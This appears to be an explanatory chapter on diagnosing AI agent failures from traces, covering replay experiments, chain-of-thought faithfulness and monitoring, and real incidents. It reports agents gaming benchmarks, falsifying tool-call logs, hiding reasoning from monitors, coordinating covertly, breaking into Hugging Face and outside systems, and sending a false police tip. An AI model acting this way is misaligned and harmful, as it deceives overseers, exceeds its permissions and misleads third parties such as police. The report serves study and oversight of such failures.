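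The model that writes the edits also receives the correct answer to the task. An edit could therefore give the agents a clue they could not have found, and the rerun would succeed even if the diagnosis was wrong.

### How often a rerun succeeds by luck

An agent that often recovers by itself can easily meet the standard of two successes in three reruns by chance. If unedited reruns from a certain step succeed 30% of the time, an edit with no effect would count as "validated" in about 22% of tests. DoVer edited an average of four attempts per run on the GAIA tasks from Who&When. If all four edits had no effect and each rerun had the same 30% chance of success, at least one edit would pass in 62% of runs.

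The 30% is an assumption, but it is close to a rate that Canale and Soulis measured. They took 62 failed runs, restored each to a random step and repeated the agent's own action there. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. That is surprisingly high because they had chosen runs in which the agent rarely recovered. When they restarted the same runs just before the first irreversible action, only 3.5% of the reruns succeeded. The chance of a lucky recovery can therefore depend heavily on where the rerun starts.

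*Repair or Resample?*, published in August 2026, compares targeted edits with plain retries on a larger scale. Three agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) each tried 200 web tasks, using a DeepSeek model at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. The researchers then tried to repair every failure in six ways:

| Method | What the agents received | Tries | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
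| Guided edit at a suspicious step | The type of problem and the evidence for it in the trace | 1 | 20.15% |
| Edit at a random step | A general request to re-check the step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Edit at the last step | The same general request | 1 | 1.31% |
| Full rerun | The task only | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun with self-reflection | The task, the failed answer and a request to reflect on it | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
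| Full rerun with criticism | The task, the failed answer and general criticism | Up to 3 | 3.73% |

Software chose the suspicious step by looking for signs such as repeated actions, unresolved errors and broken instructions, and a language model then confirmed or rejected each sign. One guided edit per run repaired 108 failures, nearly three times as many as up to three full reruns did. An extra try alone therefore can't explain most of the repairs, although four-fifths of the failures remained.

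Some successful runs also failed when repeated. The researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. At least one rerun failed in 39 of the 54 cases, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed, just over half. A run that succeeds after an edit could also fail when repeated, so a developer needs to see the repair work more than once.

Failures don't always recur in the same form. Full reruns reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% for replays that kept the steps before the failure. The gap was about 10 percentage points when replays kept two or three recorded events, such as a model's action or a tool result, and about 26 points when they kept nine or more.

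A rerun may produce the correct answer without fixing the fault. In one task, the agents had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the data. In a full rerun, the agents correctly answered "30.00%" but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a repair even though the agents still did not have the data.

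### Was it the step or the advice?

The gap between 20.15% and 3.73% might suggest that choosing the right step made the difference. But the guided edits also had better advice. At a suspicious step, the agents learned what had gone wrong and saw the evidence. At a random step, they received only a general request to check their work. Separating the two effects would require two more tests:

| | General request | Specific advice |
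|---|---|---|
| Random step | 3.73% | Not tested |
| Suspicious step | Not tested | 20.15% |

*Repair or Resample?* acknowledges that its experiment can't separate the effect of choosing a suspicious step from the effect of giving specific advice. If specific advice at a random step also repaired about 20% of failures, the choice of step would matter little. The advice would matter little if a general request at a suspicious step repaired nearly as many.

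Adding advice to the prompt locates a fault only roughly, because the advice usually stays there for every later model call. In the refund case, the agent made its mistake at the third model call, but a note to compare the dates before paying would probably help even if the developer added it before the second.

Canale and Soulis limit this problem by replacing one action and discarding any explanation that comes with it. They also subtract the success rate of an unedited control:

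causal repair = success rate after the edit − success rate after repeating the original action at the same step

They run each version five times. Of the 13 models they asked to diagnose failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest. After its edits, 55.8% of reruns succeeded, 51.3 percentage points more than without them. The study is too small to rank the models, since none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

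### Why a successful repair doesn't prove a unique cause

One run from the same study had several possible repairs. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email them about it. It failed the final check because the email was missing or incomplete. The models suggested different corrections, including these:

| Change | Success with the change | Success with the original action |
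|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up one of the customer's orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row shows one of several similar emails. Nine models chose step 43, and their versions each succeeded in at least four of five reruns. The extra lookup at step 34 may also have repaired the run, although five reruns are too few to be sure. Neither result shows that the changed step was the only cause of the failure.

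The last row shows why the control must start from the same step as the edit. From step 42, the agent succeeded three times out of five with its original action and never with the change. A developer who compared the change with unedited reruns from step 34 would have seen no successes in either set of runs and concluded that the change did no harm.

A failed repair doesn't rule out the suspected step as a cause, either. The edit may have been badly written, or the agent may have been unable to carry it out. The run may also contain two independent errors. In the earlier example of an agent that misread two invoices, correcting only one would leave the total wrong.

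*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for cases like this. It has the model choose again at a step, continues the run, and measures how the range of outcomes changes. When steps interact, it divides the credit by estimating their *Shapley values*, which average what each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. With the two invoices, whichever correction comes second fixes the total, so each gets half the credit. The method has passed tests on artificial examples with known causes, but those tests don't show how well it works on real agents.

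### Do reruns help a judge find the marked step?

Chen and colleagues tested this on TraceElephant's 220 failed runs. An LLM judge first read the trace and suggested up to three faulty steps, along with what the agent should have produced at each. For each suggested step, the software replayed the run to that point, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and let it take three more steps. The judge then used the results to revise its diagnosis.

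The reruns raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, equivalent to about seven more correct diagnoses in 220 runs. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. Without the correct answer to the task, step accuracy rose only from 26.1% to 27.6%.

The gain was probably small because the reruns could only test steps the judge had already suggested. If those steps did not include the marked one, the judge had little chance of finding it. Three steps may also be too few for a correction to affect the result. Chen and colleagues stopped each rerun at that point because longer reruns introduced more random variation, and because many runs had deeper design faults that one correction could not overcome. Their test therefore measures whether the agent behaves better for a short time, not whether it completes the task.

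The score may also understate the benefit, because each run has only one marked step.

### A fair test for one suspected step

A developer can test a single diagnosis without building a system like DoVer. A fair test has four parts:

1. Before the first rerun, write down the diagnosis, the edit and what counts as success. The edit must not contain the answer or tell the agent which action to take.
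2. Restore the run to just before the suspected step. Check that the restored copy has the same files, data and message history as the original.
3. Run the edited and unedited versions equally often, with the same model and settings. Alternate between them, so that a change in an outside service affects both.
4. Read the traces of the successful runs to check that the agent avoided the suspected mistake and did not simply guess correctly.

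The late refund makes a good example because its trace leaves two explanations open. The agent may have failed to work out that 45 days was too late, or it may have known this and ignored the rule. Suppose a team restores the run to just before the third model call and tries four versions, 20 times each. A run succeeds if the agent refuses the refund because the return window has closed. These counts are invented:

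| What the model receives | Correct refusals |
|---|---|
| The original input | 6 of 20 |
| The original input plus a neutral sentence | 7 of 20 |
| The original input plus a reminder to give refunds only when the policy allows them | 8 of 20 |
| A policy result that reads "30-day window, closed 15 days ago" | 17 of 20 |

The unedited version succeeds 30% of the time, so each edit has to be compared with that rate. Changing the policy result raises the success rate by 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 73. Adding the reminder raises it by 10 points, but the interval runs from about −18 to 36, so the reminder may have no effect. The neutral sentence is a control for whether any change to the prompt would have helped.

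These results would favour the first explanation. The agent usually follows the rule when it doesn't have to work out the dates, so the team should make `check_refund_policy` do the calculation. The team should also run the 12-day scenario to check that the new version doesn't refuse valid refunds.

If the unedited version had succeeded 16 times out of 20, the original failure would have been mostly due to chance. The third model call would still be where that run went wrong, but an edit there could raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points.

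Three runs of each version are too few. Even if all three edited runs succeed and all three unedited runs fail, the edit may have had no effect. When an edit has no effect and three of the six runs succeed, those three will all be edited runs 1 time in 20.

### What replay cannot restore

Replaying a recorded tool result shows the agent what it saw before, but doesn't repeat the tool's action. If the agent created a customer account at step 5, replaying the message "account created" doesn't create the account again. When the live part of the run begins at step 10, the agent may try to use an account that doesn't exist. *Repair or Resample?* recommends resetting the service and repeating the action, or restoring the service from its own checkpoint. Its experiments nevertheless included all 536 failures, whether or not they depended on outside data.

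Live websites also change between runs. In one of the study's replays, Wikipedia refused a request because it had received too many, although the same request had worked in the original run. This replay was meant to reproduce the original failure without any edit, but the researchers could not count it as a reproduction. In a test of an edit, a refusal like this could make a good repair look useless. Saved copies would prevent this for pages the agent visited in the original run, but an edit that sends the agent to a new page would still need the live site.

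Some actions are irreversible. Deleting a refund from the agent's message history doesn't return the money, and replaying the run with a live payment tool could pay the customer twice. A team should replay the run with a test copy of the payment system and an email tool that records messages without sending them. If the suspected step comes after a real refund, deleting the refund from only the history would also mislead the agent, because the messages would show no refund while the payment system still contained one.

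Hidden data can also make a rerun unreliable. The two AppWorld copies stored different data after the same password reset request. In another test on the same run, Liu and Lu gave both copies the same commands, including a logout. One copy still accepted the old login token and created a playlist, while the other rejected the token and created nothing. An edit tested in the first copy might succeed there and fail in the second.

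*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a similar problem with random numbers. The researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies looked identical to the originals, but 9 of the 24 continued differently with a 5% tool failure rate, and 20 did with a 20% rate. Saving the position of the random-number generator removed all the differences.

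Only comparing the restored copies with the original run, or with a copy rebuilt by repeating its actions, revealed the mismatch. Comparing the restored copies with one another would not have revealed it, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and always agreed. Nor would checking the final scores, which never changed.

An imperfect copy of the failed run can still support a fair comparison if the edited and unedited versions both start from it. The result applies to that copy, so the team needs separate evidence that the copy matches the failed run.

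If a real rerun is impossible, a language model can predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns programming and arithmetic tasks but relies on such predictions for web browsing. A prediction avoids the problems of live websites, but it can't confirm the diagnosis because it is also untested.

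## Does the written reasoning in a trace show why the agent acted?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. If a trace contains this text, reading it is much quicker than restoring a run and testing an edit. But the explanation may be incomplete or false, and a developer who trusts it may fix the wrong thing.

### Events, text and computation

Suppose the shop had recorded the refund agent's reasoning at the third model call: "The order is within the return window, so I can issue the refund."

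The tool calls and results around that sentence record events. `check_refund_policy` returned "30-day window" and the agent requested `issue_refund`, regardless of what the model wrote about either. The model generated the sentence itself in the same way as its reply to the customer. The trace proves that the model wrote the sentence, but not that it requested the refund for that reason.

The computation inside the model produced the request, and ordinary tracing doesn't record that computation. The written reasoning has some effect on it, because the model reads its earlier text as it generates each new token. Other parts of the prompt, such as an angry message from the customer, can also affect the result without appearing in the reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) calls reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation that drives the answer.

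A reader can easily find some unfaithful reasoning by comparing the text with the agent's next action. MAST lists this mismatch between stated reasoning and action as a failure mode. An influence that the text doesn't mention is harder to find because the text and the action may still agree.

### How much of the reasoning reaches a trace

Tracing software can save only the text it receives. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can record all of the reasoning. Commercial providers often return less. In late 2025, their interfaces worked like this:

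| Provider | Reasoning text that developers could get |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The full text, in a separate field from the answer |
| Anthropic | The full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a summary for the Claude 4 models |
| Google | A summary, on request |
| OpenAI | A summary, on request; otherwise nothing readable |

Providers can change this with any new model, so a team should check the documentation for the model it uses. When GPT-6 Astra came out, there were rumours that it was "hiding" its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines those rumours.

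In ADK, a reasoning summary arrives as part of the model's response, so the settings for capturing message text also apply to it. If the provider returns no reasoning text, the token counts may still show that the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, but the developer can't read them.

A summary can also leave out the one sentence that mattered. Most of the tests described below used the full reasoning, so a developer who has only summaries should expect to miss more.

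### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

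Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some of their prompts, the positions of the correct answers to the example questions followed a pattern. In others, an authority figure seemed to favour one answer. Both cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and information that seemed to have been improperly obtained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is no more trustworthy than a short one. Anthropic also trained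 models in settings where they could score highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which is called *reward hacking*. The models learned to do this but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

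How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with someone 53.9% of the time. The second figure is a concern for agents that serve customers, because if a customer's insistence leads an agent to break the refund policy, the agent may well give some other justification in its reasoning.

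These rates depend on what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the highest and lowest rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. On hints that invited agreement, two of the methods agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from the classifier, but the gap between Young's best and worst models is much too large to be explained that way.

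Recording the reasoning is still far better than keeping only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the influence about two-thirds of the time.

These findings all concern multiple-choice questions with one planted influence. In a real trace, nobody knows in advance which influence to look for, and an agent's decision may depend on dozens of earlier messages. Young reports one result that is mildly encouraging for people who diagnose failures. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If agents behave similarly, they may be more likely to mention the influences that spoil a run, but the result comes from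 a single model from early 2025.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes "illogical shortcuts", in which a model makes an unjustified leap and presents the result as if it followed. The researchers had models reread their own solutions in a separate conversation and look for clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its solutions in which a person had confirmed a shortcut. The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, so a developer who used this check on a trace would get many false alarms.

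### Altering the reasoning

A second kind of test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then had the models answer. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning removed, it probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using the text. The results varied widely between tasks, so the same model can depend on its written reasoning for one problem and barely use it for another.

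For the late refund, a developer could change the recorded sentence to "The order is outside the return window" and let the model continue from there. If the model still requested the refund, the original sentence probably didn't lead to the request. If it refused, the sentence affected the decision, although something else might have led the model to write it. This test needs a model that will continue from edited reasoning, which usually means an open-weight one.

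The two kinds of test find different problems. A model might follow its written reasoning exactly and still fail the hint test, because the hint determined which reasoning it wrote.

### What a penalty on the reasoning did

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work.

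The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the course of training, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

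The 61% drop is easy to misread because it measures how often certain terms appeared. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the suspicious features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. On that assumption, the number of shortcuts it mentioned fell by only about 10%, and much of the drop in terminology came from the model discussing them more briefly or in blander words. Someone searching the traces for keywords would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

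This was one small run, and the model never became a product. OpenAI has also accidentally graded models' reasoning, and its investigation found substantial effects unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence as largely but not completely reassuring. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, may explain the difference. In its early 2025 experiments, light training against a judge that read the reasoning improved the agents' behaviour, but heavy training taught them to hide their intentions.

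A developer cannot tell from a trace how much pressure of this kind the model's provider applied. The agent may have taken a shortcut even if its reasoning doesn't mention one.

### When the reasoning is good evidence

Incomplete reasoning can still contain a lot of information. In *CoT Monitoring*, an LLM judge detected reward hacking by a coding agent running on o3-mini far better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reached a similar conclusion about newer models such as GPT-5 Thinking.

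*Monitoring Monitorability*, the source of that second result, scores a judge by multiplying the share of misbehaving runs it catches by the share of harmless runs it clears. A judge that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores zero. Scores generally rose when models reasoned for longer.

The case for trusting written reasoning is strongest when the model can't do the task without it. Most people need to write down intermediate results to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and models have similar limits. When a model can only do a necessary step in writing, that step has to appear in the text in some form. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to defend reading models' reasoning as an imperfect but promising safety method. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the idea in August 2025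 by giving models hints so complicated that they had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint.

By that standard, the written reasoning is a poor guide to why the agent made the late refund decision. The model can compare 45 days with 30 without writing out any steps, so it could have decided before it wrote any reasoning. The written reasoning is more useful for a long reconciliation of invoices, because an error in the total can often be traced to a specific step in the working.

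Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing any steps, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student 6 minutes or less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this ability to better base models, which predict text more accurately before any further training. draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

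Changes in model design may add to the effect. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. That extra computation leaves no text for a trace to record. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the model's system card reporting that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

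Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models mostly failed when told to reshape their reasoning. By November, OpenAI was warning that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control.

Training can also make reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method helped in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Reasoning that predicts the output well is useful for diagnosis, but it could still be a rationalisation of a choice the model had already made.

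### Checking a stated reason

The recorded events in a trace can correct an agent's account of its work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on programming tasks. The automatic graders marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected a bug in the graders. Checking the code showed that the explanations were wrong, because they gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but anyone with the trace could compare the explanations with the code in the same way.

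In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it in its final message. The engine calls show what Astra did, but not whether it thought engines were allowed. Hoang then added that "your own ability" meant the model's own thinking, and Astra did not use the engine in any of five games. The wording affected its behaviour, but Astra may have misunderstood the first version or recognised a loophole that the second version closed.

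A sensible working rule is to treat each stated reason as a hypothesis. The developer first checks it against the tool results and the instructions in the model's input. If the repair is expensive or the mistake is serious, the next step is to change the fact that the reason refers to and rerun from that step, with an unedited control. For the late refund, that might look like this:

| Reasoning before the refund request | Comparison with the trace | Possible intervention |
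|---|---|---|
| "Delivered 45 days ago, so within the 30-day window." | Both numbers match the tool results, but the comparison is wrong. | Have the policy tool return "window closed". |
| "Delivered 15 days ago, so within the window." | `look_up_order` returned 45 days. | Return the delivery date in a clearer format. |
| "Regular customers get an exception." | No instruction or tool result mentions an exception. | State in the policy result that there are no exceptions. |
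| No mention of the policy | There is no stated reason to check. | Change one suspected influence at a time, such as the tone of the customer's message. |

The comparison in the third row shows that the exception doesn't exist, but the model may have invented it to justify a refund it was going to issue anyway. If the model keeps issuing refunds after the policy result rules out exceptions, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

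## What have traces shown about benchmark scores and real incidents?

Researchers have read the steps behind benchmark scores and found agents that looked up the test answers, and a test whose own code gave answers away. AI companies have reviewed their records and found break-ins and a false tip to the police, sometimes months after the event.

### Reading the logs behind a leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the findings from the logs about scoring are still relevant.

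Nobody could read that much text, so Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a search tool from the AI oversight lab Transluce. The user describes a kind of behaviour, and a language model looks for examples of it across thousands of transcripts. The researchers searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks for instruction violations, failed tool calls, self-correction, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts.

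The shortcuts damaged the scores most. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the set of web-search questions also used in Who&When, an agent found the expected answer online instead of working it out. Some agents found it in the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

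Failed runs also differed in ways the score did not reflect. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or publishes a user's credit card details. In the customer-service runs, the researchers found agents booking flights with the wrong card.

The tests themselves partly caused some failures. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, agents got conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find the information. The benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank, but those in the software around the agent were to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

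The researchers hand-checked only a sample of the transcripts that Docent flagged, so there may have been more than eight looked-up answers.

Kapoor and colleagues write that they can't tell whether fixing a failure would have saved the run or only exposed the next error, because they couldn't afford the replays needed to find out. They also found that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This doesn't establish that checking helps, because agents may also find it easier to check their work on tasks they can already do.

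Docent is most useful when nobody knows which transcripts to open. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, has a viewer for reading an agent's run step by step. A team can use a search tool like Docent to find suspicious runs, then read them in a viewer like Inspect's to check whether the suspicions were right.

### Scores that the logs overturned

The most expensive flaw found through log analysis was in τ-bench, the airline and retail benchmark. Its official code includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when they found in the logs that some of the examples were tasks from the test itself. They discarded all of the agent's results.

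The scores could not have revealed the leak, because a copied solution and an original one both count as a pass. A log of the agent's outputs might not have revealed it either, since the leaked tasks were in the prompt. This is one more reason to record what the model received.

Reading runs also changed how scores were interpreted in 2026, as when Cao and colleagues reranked two models on τ-bench. A more extreme case is ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. An agent that follows the rules should therefore succeed on no more than about 60% to 70% of the targets.

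When OpenAI ran the benchmark in July 2026, agents worked out within hours how to generate the secret code that counts as proof of success on any task. They hesitated to use it because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version had no such check, so it would have accepted the codes. A near-perfect score on those runs would have been a sign of cheating, and only the transcripts could have shown the cheating.

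### What investigators could count in the Hugging Face attack

Some of those agents later broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher examine the records at its offices for six days.

They had two main sources. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

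METR used these records to count roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's own server logs could have shown the intrusion, but not the discussions that led to it.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. That sample would exaggerate the share of agents that took part. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any use of the board.

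The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times for each run. The investigators had to estimate when each action happened, which an ordinary trace would have recorded, and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

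A more serious problem was that agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, so that the recorded call or its output didn't match what had happened. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases.

Tool calls and their results are normally the most reliable part of a trace, but only while the agent can't interfere with the software that runs the tools or records the results. A second record, kept by the service that carries out the call, would help expose a false entry, provided the agent can't alter that record too.

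### Who read the transcripts

People read only a small part of this material. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

METR describes these AI analysts as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's conduct without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

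GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but said they might not have detected a lie. They also judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. A team in a similar position could give some of the transcripts to a model from another developer and compare the findings.

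### How firmly the records show a motive

The Decoder reported early on, citing OpenAI, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. But after reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked.

Part of the evidence is the agents' written reasoning. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that the reason agents gave most often was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it. Others said they wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared credentials and computers. Stated reasons can be incomplete or false, so they would be weak evidence on their own.

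The agents' actions support the same conclusion. Stolen solutions would have been of little use to them, because they could already generate the code for any task and many were confident that their own task was impossible. They lacked a way to make a forged success look genuine, and they had spent days working on that problem before the attack.

The agents' motive is still less certain than the figure of 700 agents, because the figure is based mainly on what the agents did and the motive is inferred partly from what they wrote. A direct test would be to tell new copies of the agents that the scorer doesn't read transcripts and see whether they still attack. The investigators could not run this test on the main model, an internal one behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

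The transcripts also do not show where the behaviour came from. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. The agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about training. It also excluded events after 13 July, though OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its systems after that date.

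OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

### Recorded in July, found in September

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents involving real systems, as Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July.

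That review had missed a batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, a wider search found one more case, the fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January. Anthropic disclosed it in September. The wider search covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as the first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

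The records also contained part of the explanation. In these evaluations, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Someone who saw only the attacks would not have known about that instruction. The Next Web writes that Claude believed it, which the instruction makes plausible but doesn't prove.

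On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a broader set of cases on real websites. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal impact.

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site contained no description, and submitted the form anonymously.

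Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) | Anthropic tells the police | 81 or 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished a technical review, which took up the last nine or ten days. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, it might never have found the tip.

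According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only from Anthropic, then found it among the website's submissions, already marked as spam. Both organisations had the tip on file for more than two months without knowing that an AI had written it.

Common automatic checks could easily have missed it. The form went through, so there was probably no error to search for. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. A judge that looked only for those actions might have passed the run. To catch it, someone would have had to check, for example, whether the agent had sent false information to a real organisation.

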